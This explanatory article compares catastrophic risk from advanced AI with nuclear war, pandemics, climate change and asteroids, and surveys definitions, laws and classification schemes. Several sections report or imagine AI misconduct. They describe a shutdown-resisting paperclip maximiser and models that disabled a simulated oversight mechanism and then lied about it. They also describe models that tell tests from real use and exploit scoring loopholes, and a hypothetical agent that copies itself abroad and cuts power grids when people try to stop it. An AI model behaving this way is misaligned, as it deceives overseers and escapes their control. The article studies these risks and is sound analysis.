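# Catastrophic risk from advanced AI compared with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and asteroids

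## Which dangers are compared, and how could AI cause a catastrophe?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event or process that does serious harm worldwide. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of humanity. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Lists of such risks usually include nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Many now also include advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a 2022 US law, has nearly the same list but uses "emerging technologies" in place of AI. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) say that the criteria for choosing these hazards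 are unclear.

Some people compare the dangers to set priorities. Governments have limited money and attention, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the possible causes of extinction partly to help them decide how much weight each deserves. Other people compare the dangers to argue for cooperation. If fear of nuclear war could bring enemies to negotiate, they argue, a danger from AI that threatens everyone might too.

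Comparing AI with older dangers may also offer lessons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) begins with an incident in October 1962, when US warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba. The submarine's captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that humanity has survived nuclear weapons mostly by luck and should not rely on luck again with AI.

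### The older dangers

A large nuclear war would kill people at once through blast, fire and radiation. More could die afterwards of hunger, because smoke from burning cities and oilfields might block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect scientists call nuclear winter.

A natural pandemic spreads through contact between people, or between people and animals. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and diseases European colonists carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. An engineered pandemic would start with a pathogen that someone had modified to be deadlier or more contagious and then released, on purpose or by accident. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two versions from the literature: a "wildfire" pandemic that breaks the supply of food, water and power, and a "stealth" one that infects most of humanity before symptoms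 appear.

Climate change causes harm through drought, flood, heat, famine and disease. The worst cases involve feedback, such as thawing permafrost releasing methane, which causes further warming. A hotter climate may also worsen other threats.

A large asteroid would throw enough dust into the stratosphere to dim the sun and stop plants from growing. The impact of one about ten kilometres wide in what is now Mexico 66 million years ago is the leading explanation for the end of the dinosaurs. A supervolcanic eruption would block sunlight in much the same way. Newer evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption of Toba, 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped out humanity, although researchers once thought it had.

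### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Researchers describe several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, rather than a single mechanism like an asteroid's dust or a pandemic's virus. Some of these would cause harm through one of the older dangers. Researchers also classify the risks differently. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat competition between developers as a separate source of risk, while Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat it as a factor that makes every other AI risk more likely and more severe. They add that most real cases would combine several causes.

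Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, and the system may be working as designed. The standard scenario is an engineered pandemic. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A similar group might use an AI assistant to choose a pathogen, explain the laboratory work and help when a step failed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens. They assume the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, which AI might multiply many times over. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery AI to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX.

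The assumption of proportionality is the weak step, because turning a list of molecules into a weapon takes much more work, and few people want to kill at random, whatever their skills. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found it hard to judge how much material barriers still hold attackers back in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Several AI companies nonetheless added safeguards to new models in 2025, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

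Misalignment is a different problem, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it arises. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without improving the answers. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

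Such faults are a nuisance in a weak system, but in a strong one they could lead to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. This would require a system that is able to undermine oversight, tends to use that ability, and has the opportunity to do so, for example through access to computing infrastructure.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) sets out the logic of the best-known scenario, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than skilled people, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and prevents anyone from switching it off, because it could not make paperclips if it were off. Staying in operation and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal,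 so systems with very different goals could come to resist people in the same way.

Simple changes to the machine's goal don't fix the problem. If the goal is only a million paperclips, the machine can always make it slightly more likely that its count is right by checking again, so it uses up the planet in checking. Adding an off switch doesn't work either. A system that gives being switched off too low a score will resist it, and one that gives it too high a score will provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If designers set the score so that the system is indifferent, it has reason to gamble and to force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly.

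All of this assumes a machine that strictly maximises a score. Burden and colleagues point out that humans are generally intelligent and do not obviously behave that way, so a future AI might not either. Laboratory evidence supports a more modest concern. When researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of this. The researchers had designed the situation to elicit such behaviour, and experts still disagree widely about what it implies. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

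A race between states could start a war that neither side chose. Suppose two rivals let AI systems run their cyber-defences and answer attacks, because each fears that waiting for human approval would make it the slower side. One system mistakes a fault for an attack and strikes back, the other responds, and the exchange spreads to conventional weapons before any officer has read the first alert. Nobody would have time to object, as Arkhipov did when he argued with his captain. In a race between companies, a hurried developer may skip safety tests or let a dangerous model leak or be stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such failures with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The war scenario depends on governments giving AI systems the authority to retaliate, so a political decision could prevent it more directly than the other routes to catastrophe.

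AI could also help a few people take power and keep it. According to *AI-enabled coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and even established democracies are at risk. For example, a president could replace much of the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only the president, then cancel an election. Earlier plotters needed soldiers and clerks, any of whom might refuse. Forethought also warns of AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and of small groups with exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A regime that used AI for surveillance and censorship might be very hard to remove. Grey and Segerie count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, so AI could cause one this way without mass death. It is doubtful that any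 regime could be permanent, though, since none has been so far.

In the slowest route, people lose power gradually, without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions need human work. About 60% of US national income goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep their human staff lose to firms that don't, and wages stop being people's main source of income. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has little incentive to represent its citizens. At first they might live well on dividends or a basic income while their influence shrinks. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling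 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to people being unable to afford to survive.

One objection is that people would notice this and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. There is also little sign so far of the first step, in which AI replaces human workers. Studies of Denmark and the United States reviewed by Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, though other research found a decline among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to it.

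### How capable AI is in late 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, and that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. Their evidence was published before December 2025. The length of task that agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the half-hour figure understates what agents can do in late 2026. Leading systems had also reached gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The danger has become harder to judge because models now regularly distinguish tests from real use, and they find loopholes that earn a good score without doing the intended work. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until a model is in use.

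### How the field formed

Novelists imagined the end of humanity before scientists studied it. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills everyone but the narrator, and in 1863 Samuel Butler wrote about a catastrophe caused by machines. Scientific concern grew out of the atomic bomb (Beard and Torres, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, 2024). Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and its Doomsday Clock first appeared in 1947. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Environmental warnings followed, including *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the stratosphere with dust, and their idea helped prompt research on nuclear winter. Most of these scientists worked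 on one danger at a time.

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom treated these dangers as one subject and widened the concern from extinction to anything that would permanently cut short humanity's potential. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume he edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, grouped its chapters into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts.

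Concern about AI had separate origins. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe advanced AI, but it later switched to studying the dangers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compared AI with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, and gave his own estimate of the risk from each.

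Research centres opened during the same period as the books. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and has since closed. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute date from the early 2010s, and the Future of Life Institute from 2014. Much of the funding came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to identify how to do the most good. Sundaram and Mani found that about 65% of the field's publications came from authors in the United States and Britain, and about 1% from authors in Africa.

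Early researchers of catastrophic risk sorted dangers by cause and followed each from trigger to disaster. The familiar list of AI, asteroids and nuclear war reflects this approach. Beard and Torres describe a newer group that objects to it, arguing that a modest shock can bring down a society that is already fragile. These researchers think the dangers cannot be fully separated. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world struggling after a nuclear war, which might not have the resources to divert an asteroid.

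## How large must a harm be to count as a global catastrophe?

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a catastrophe. Published thresholds range from about fifty people seriously injured to nearly everyone dead, and several researchers concede that the numbers are arbitrary. The choice of threshold still matters because the same event can easily pass one and fall far short of another.

### Deaths and losses

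Bostrom and Ćirković, in their 2008 volume, used "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They also wrote that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses would count as a global catastrophe. According to Sundaram and Mani, this is the most widely used definition in the field. It is unclear whether Covid-19 qualifies on deaths alone, because the usual count of 7 million is below the threshold but the highest estimates, around 20 million, are well above it.

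The common threshold of a tenth of humanity, now about 830 million people, dates from a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. In *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*, the foundation mentions a version that also counts people who are seriously harmed. Few events in history have reached this level. Sundaram and Mani name the Black Death as one, but the 1918 influenza fell short even on the highest estimate.

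In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a threshold of 25% of the world's population lost, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They wanted to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those humanity has already lived through, and they called a 10% loss "global decimation". In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh had defined a global catastrophe without a number, as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. Their definition is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to say in advance which events would meet it.

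Forecasters need a threshold that anyone can check afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament for experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. Because of the five-year limit, a hotter climate that killed a billion people at a steady rate over fifty years would not count as a catastrophe, and neither would harm from AI that built up slowly.

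*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, uses a much lower threshold. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and may change their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The 272 experts judged how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do within five years, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech published, covers ten kinds of harm, several of which involve no deaths. "Authoritarian lock-in", the abolition of human rights and a total surveillance state all count as catastrophic. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it by the most severe one.

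The money threshold matters because $100 billion is a far lower bar than a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. The scale's thresholds work out to $100,000 per death, compared with $1 million for Bostrom and Ćirković's. The scale also leaves a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below the 10% chance of catastrophe they use for comparison.

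### Definitions in law

US law defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction only, which is narrower than most researchers' usage. These definitions, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The separate bill died in the Senate, as LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) records, but Congress passed the measure that December as part of a defence act. The act gives no figures, but vague definitions are enough for its main requirement, which is that the Department of Homeland Security assess these risks and report to Congress every ten years.

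California's SB 53 places duties on AI companies, so it needs a sharper line. The text that the state enacted in September 2025, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how it comes about. The risk must be foreseeable and material. A company's model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

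- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft of the law, which the California State Assembly analysed in 2025, set the threshold at more than 100 people. The final version equates one death or serious injury with $20 million of property damage, 200 times the rate in the Delphi study. It excludes harm from the lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information that was already public in a similar form. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how much damage other models do.

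The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same definition almost word for word. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths or financial loss. The European Commission's *Article 3*, as it stood in May 2026, requires the risk to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110* gives major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes as examples.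 Because the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, a risk may stop being systemic once ordinary models have the same abilities.

### When is a catastrophe existential?

Bostrom's standard definition of existential risk covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's shorter version covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He leaves the threshold vague, but says that for a catastrophe to qualify, very little of that potential can remain.

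In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Greaves argues that existential catastrophe can't be defined simply as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Extinction also need not be a catastrophe if humans evolve into another species or give way to other beings with equally good lives. Some outcomes that people survive might be about as bad as extinction, such as a war that leaves a few survivors farming for subsistence forever.

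Greaves then asks whether to judge an event by how things turn out or by what people could expect when it happened. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and seems certain to last. If we judge by the outcome, nobody can yet say whether an existential catastrophe has happened, because the regime might fall. Judging by the outcome also means that helping someone across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if, through a long chain of accidents, it led to such a dictatorship a century later. Greaves thinks one could live with this result, but she prefers to judge by expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

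In simplified form, her test is that an event C is an existential catastrophe if

V₀ − V_C > α(V₀ − V_X).

V₀ is the expected value of the future before the event, V_C is its expected value given the event, and V_X is its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. The fraction α must be large. Greaves suggests 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable.

One of Greaves's examples is a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 100 units before the takeover and would be worth zero after extinction. Under the dictatorship, it is worth 5 if the regime lasts and 100 if it falls, so its expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. The takeover has destroyed about 94% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if α is 90%. If the regime does fall, she would say that an existential catastrophe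 happened and was followed by an equally large piece of good luck.

The same example is a problem for definitions based on lost potential. If potential means the best future still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because there is still a 1 in 100 chance of a good future. Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could would exclude many of the feared outcomes, which are disasters because people fail to act wisely. Greaves concludes that the only workable meaning of lost potential is lost expected value.

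Greaves refines her definition in two ways. First, she counts only what an event would bring about, not what it merely reveals. If a regime secretly used AI to make itself permanent and people learned this only years later, the news would make the future look much worse, but it would be odd to call the news the catastrophe. Second, she requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise, a short episode of severe enough suffering could qualify even if life then returned to normal.

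### Why nobody has to die

Under a permanent dictatorship, or after a permanent loss of control to AI, humanity would lose the chance of a much better future. A post on the definitions by the research group Convergence Analysis quotes Ord, who compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the long-term loss may be catastrophic. Ord argues that if humanity's potential is much greater than what it has achieved so far, even locking in today's world would be an existential catastrophe.

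Whether a harm is large enough to count depends on a judgement about how good the future could otherwise be. Someone who expects the future to look much like the present will think little is lost if humanity survives but never advances much further. Bostrom had very high hopes for the future in 2002, and one of his types of existential disaster was a world where people live on but never develop into "posthumanity". A reader who doesn't want a posthuman future has no reason to call its loss a disaster.

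Whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe also depends on what the AI systems do with their power. Greaves notes that it need not be one, even if humans die out, provided that the AI has good experiences of its own or creates many other beings that live well. Other definitions exclude takeovers in which nobody dies. The Future of Life Institute's definition requires the death of everyone, or of so many people that the survivors cannot rebuild. Sundaram and Mani count only extinction and the irreversible collapse of society as existential, and use "global catastrophic risk" only for events from which recovery is possible. Under their definitions, a permanent takeover that left society running would be neither existential nor globally catastrophic.

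### Four scenarios

Four imaginary events make the differences easier to see.

- **Cyberattack:** An AI agent based on an advanced model, acting without human oversight, shuts down hospitals in one country. The attack kills 200 people and does $500 million of damage.
- **Epidemic:** A terrorist group makes a virus with expert-level help from an advanced AI model. The virus spreads worldwide, kills two million people and costs $2 trillion.
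- **War:** A nuclear war in which AI plays no part kills a billion people, about 12% of humanity, within two years. Civilisation has a 90% chance of recovering fully.
- **Takeover:** Advanced AI systems escape their developers' control and govern the world permanently. Nobody dies and people live as comfortably as before, but the future is worth only a twentieth of what it would have been.

| Definition | Cyberattack | Epidemic | War | Takeover |
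|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious damage to well-being worldwide (Bostrom and Ćirković) | No | Probably | Yes | Debatable |
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion (Bostrom and Ćirković) | No | No | Yes | No |
| More than 10% killed or seriously harmed (Global Challenges Foundation) | No | No | Yes | Debatable |
| More than 10% dead within five years (2022 tournament) | No | No | Yes | No |
| 25% dead and critical systems disrupted (Kemp and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
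| Global system pushed past its resilience (Baum and Handoh) | No | Debatable | Yes | Probably |
| At least 10% dead or humanity's path altered, with recovery possible (Sundaram and Mani) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Over a million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm (Saeri and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilisation harmed or set back globally (US act) | No | Debatable | Yes | Probably |
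| More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property, through an advanced model (California, New York) | Yes | Yes | No | Only if property losses pass $1 billion |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Probably | Probably | No | Probably |
| Extinction (US act), or fewer than 5,000 survivors (tournament) | No | No | No | No |
| Extinction, or irreversible collapse (Sundaram and Mani) | No | No | Probably not | No |
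| Extinction, or mass death without the means to rebuild (Future of Life Institute) | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Long-term potential destroyed (Bostrom, Ord) | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Most expected value permanently lost (Greaves) | No | No | No | Yes |

Comparing AI with nuclear war by the 10% threshold means counting harm from AI only if it kills people on the scale of a world war. A forecaster in the 2022 tournament who thought AI was likely to take over without bloodshed could not have expressed that view by giving a high probability of catastrophe. A low estimate on that question is therefore evidence about mass death, but little evidence about whether people will stay in control.

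California's threshold has the opposite bias. The cyberattack and the epidemic both count, although the epidemic is ten thousand times deadlier, and the war doesn't count because no AI model contributed to it. This is reasonable in a law about AI developers. But a company that reports a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 may mean an accident that injures 51 people. The tournament's threshold is about 16 million times higher, so such a report cannot show that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war.

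The Delphi study's threshold is also too low for that comparison. It puts the epidemic in the same class as a war that kills 500 times as many people. The study's experts might give AI a much higher chance of catastrophe than the forecasters did, even if they expected no worse outcomes.

Greaves's definition reverses the order of the war and the takeover. The takeover is an existential catastrophe even though it kills nobody, while the war kills a billion people but isn't one, because it destroys only about a tenth of the future's expected value. Many people would find this ranking hard to accept, and it relies on the view that the lives of people not yet born matter a great deal. Greaves acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether even premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some think an action is bad only if it is bad for particular people, and others give much more weight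 to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. If either group is right, extinction is a poor standard for measuring other disasters, and her test would need a different standard.

A fair comparison uses the same threshold of harm and the same time period for every danger. It also measures permanent loss of human control separately, because AI is the only danger on the usual list that could plausibly cause it without first killing a large part of humanity.

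## How does the danger from AI differ in kind from the others, and where do they overlap?

A misaligned AI system might notice that people were trying to stop it and change its plans, which an asteroid can't do. Advanced AI also differs from the older dangers in speed, in warning time and in what people would give up by holding it back. The table compares them. Its last column describes loss of control rather than misuse, because misuse often works through one of the older dangers, such as a pandemic.

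| Feature | Asteroid impact | Pandemic | Climate change | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | Natural, accidental or deliberate | Human, unintended | Human, deliberate or by mistake | Human, usually unintended |
| Can the threat plan and adapt? | No | A pathogen evolves but cannot plan; an attacker can | No | The warring states can | Possibly, and perhaps better than people |
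| How harm spreads | Dust in the atmosphere | Infection and travel | Atmosphere, oceans, food supply | Missiles, then smoke | Computer networks, markets, people who rely on AI |
| Speed | Hours, then years of cold | Weeks to years | Decades to centuries | Minutes to days, then years of hunger | Disputed |
| Warning time | Years, if astronomers spot it | Weeks, or none if symptoms come late | Decades | Minutes for a missile, longer for a crisis | Unknown; a system might hide the signs |
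| Chance of recovery | Good, unless the asteroid is very large | Good in every recorded case | Slow and partial | Probable but untested | Poor, if the loss of control is permanent |
| Past cases | Ancient impacts and small recent ones | Many | Current warming and older natural shifts | Two bombs in 1945, and several near misses | Only minor incidents |
| Who controls the technology | Space agencies, for deflection | Laboratories and health agencies | Governments, firms and billions of consumers | Nine governments | A few companies and governments, plus anyone who can download a model |
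| Benefits given up by restraint | None | Some research | Cheap fossil energy | Deterrence, as governments see it | Possibly very large |

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so several entries in the last column are guesses.

### The features that matter most

The ability to plan could help an attacker kill the last survivors of a catastrophe. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses the term "agency risk" for a danger in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody. A virus would probably miss submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples, but an agent that wanted no survivors could work out where they would hide. Human attackers can plan too, though a superintelligence might out-plan everyone defending against it.

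Planning also makes safety tests less reliable, because AI models can often tell a test from real use. None of this applies to an AI system whose goals don't conflict with people's, so the difference in kind depends on how often very capable systems turn out to be misaligned.

The other large difference is whether survivors can recover. A pandemic ends when the pathogen runs out of people to infect, and the smoke from a nuclear war eventually falls out of the sky, so survivors can rebuild. A superintelligent system in control of the world could keep preventing people from regaining power. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) argues that conventional disaster response, such as recovery and compensation, is inadequate for dangers that leave little time to react and no second chance. Only failures of very strong AI systems fit this description, since people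 can switch off a weak system and learn from its failure.

Researchers disagree about speed partly because they have different scenarios in mind. Gradual disempowerment might take decades, and a takeover far less time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as an example of slow change with a sudden result. Automated trading had spread through US stock markets over several years. Then one very large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading programs, wiped almost $1 trillion off share values before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The paper's precedent for a sudden takeover is the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the army conspired in secret, overthrew the elected president and began 17 years of dictatorship. Both are weak precedents, since the market recovered at once and humans carried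 out the coup, whereas epidemiologists can study many real pandemics.

### How researchers classify the dangers

Avin and colleagues describe a global catastrophe by asking which critical system breaks down, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include the climate, the cells of the body, food supply and health care. Failures can spread through natural processes such as wind, human networks such as air travel, or replicators (things that copy themselves). Prevention can fail because of individuals, relations between people, institutions, or gaps that no single institution covers.

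Suppose a laboratory worker catches a modified influenza virus and flies home before feeling ill. The first system to fail is the human body. Health care and electricity may then fail as staff fall sick. The virus is a biological replicator that spreads through the air and the transport network. Prevention failed because the worker ignored a procedure, the laboratory employed too few safety staff, and no outside agency enforced the rules.

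Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its experiments. The agent copies itself to rented computers abroad and, when the authorities try to shut it down, disables power grids and payment systems. The technological systems fail first, and people die later from lack of water, food and medicine. The agent is a digital replicator on a human network, so it spreads far faster than the virus. Prevention failed because an engineer dismissed a strange log entry, the company skipped a test to keep up with a competitor, and no international body was monitoring such work.

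The harm arises differently in the two cases, but prevention fails in almost the same way. Avin and colleagues designed the scheme to find such overlaps. For example, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them.

The scheme fits AI less well in two respects. It attributes failures of prevention to human weakness and has no category for a threat that deliberately defeats prevention, as the agent did when it responded to the shutdown with power cuts. It also doesn't easily cover gradual disempowerment, in which food, power and health care might all keep working while people lose their influence.

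Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object to the field's concentration on spectacular triggers. They write existential risk as a product:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human society, and exposure is the point where the two meet. An earthquake is a risk only if buildings that it can knock down stand in an earthquake zone. Some vulnerabilities, such as the need for food, come from being human. Others come from omission (no asteroid defence), negligence (the same security flaw in computer chips all over the world) or intention (an intelligence service that keeps a software flaw secret so that it can exploit it later).

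This suggests that replacing flawed chips or disconnecting power stations from the internet would lower the risk from the runaway agent even if nobody solved misalignment. The formula is only a way of organising ideas, because its terms have no units. It also works best when the terms are independent, which they might not be if a superintelligence could find a new weakness each time people repaired an old one. Liu and colleagues accept that a few hazards are so extreme that vulnerability hardly matters, but they argue that AI at or below human ability could cause enough trouble for the other terms to matter.

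Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do use probabilities. They picture three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. The probability of extinction from a given danger is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic has c = 10%, g = 20% and e = 1%. Its chance of causing extinction is 0.02%. An AI agent with the same c and g but an e of 50%, because it hunts for survivors, has a 1% chance, which is fifty times higher.

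Since halving any of the three terms halves p, money is best spent on whichever term is cheapest to halve. With a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and almost impossible to reduce, so deflection and food stocks are better investments than emergency response. This advice is harder to apply to AI, because one system could attack all three layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between layers.

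They also sort dangers by how they get past each layer. An asteroid strike that ruins harvests is natural in origin, large from the start, and deadly because it damages the human habitat. A pandemic started by terrorists is malicious, grows in a cascade, and reaches people because they carry it with them. In 2020 they classed the AI agent as an "unseen" risk, meaning the few people who trigger it don't know of the danger. That label is out of date because developers now discuss loss of control openly. By the scheme's definitions it would now be an accident, which is harm that people foresee but don't intend.

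Avin et al. and Cotton-Barratt et al. each include one AI scenario, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares six AI dangers on seven dimensions: whether the harm is intended, whether a model causes it by succeeding or by failing, whether humans or AI systems are responsible, whether one agent or several are involved, whether the chain of causes is simple or full of feedback, whether the harm reaches outsiders, and whether it is direct or secondary. For example, harm from a weapon made with AI's help is intended, direct and caused by one human attacker, while gradual loss of control is unintended and emerges from many interacting agents.

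Some of the ratings are doubtful. The paper describes the harm from biological weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved, although a pandemic would mainly kill bystanders. Its author concedes that the dimensions are subjective. The broader result is more convincing, that a pathogen made with AI has more in common with one made without AI than with gradual disempowerment.

### What would a year's delay do to total risk?

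Bostrom also distinguished risks by how they build up over time. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear arsenals brings another chance of nuclear war. A transition risk comes from a change, such as building superintelligence for the first time, and mostly ends when the change is complete.

Delaying superintelligence therefore gives researchers more time to make it safe, but it also prolongs our exposure to the state risks, which a safe superintelligence might be able to end. McAleese (2022) estimated both effects in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

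McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. For the state risks he used estimates from Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage about a 1 in 1,000 chance each of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He gave natural pandemics a 1 in 10,000 chance, and asteroids, eruptions and other natural dangers a combined 1 in 10,000. These add up to 0.32% a century, or about 0.003% a year. On these figures, delaying superintelligence by a year would remove about one percentage point of AI risk and add 0.003 points of state risk, so the reduction would be about 300 times the increase. A delay of a thousand years would add only about three points of state risk.

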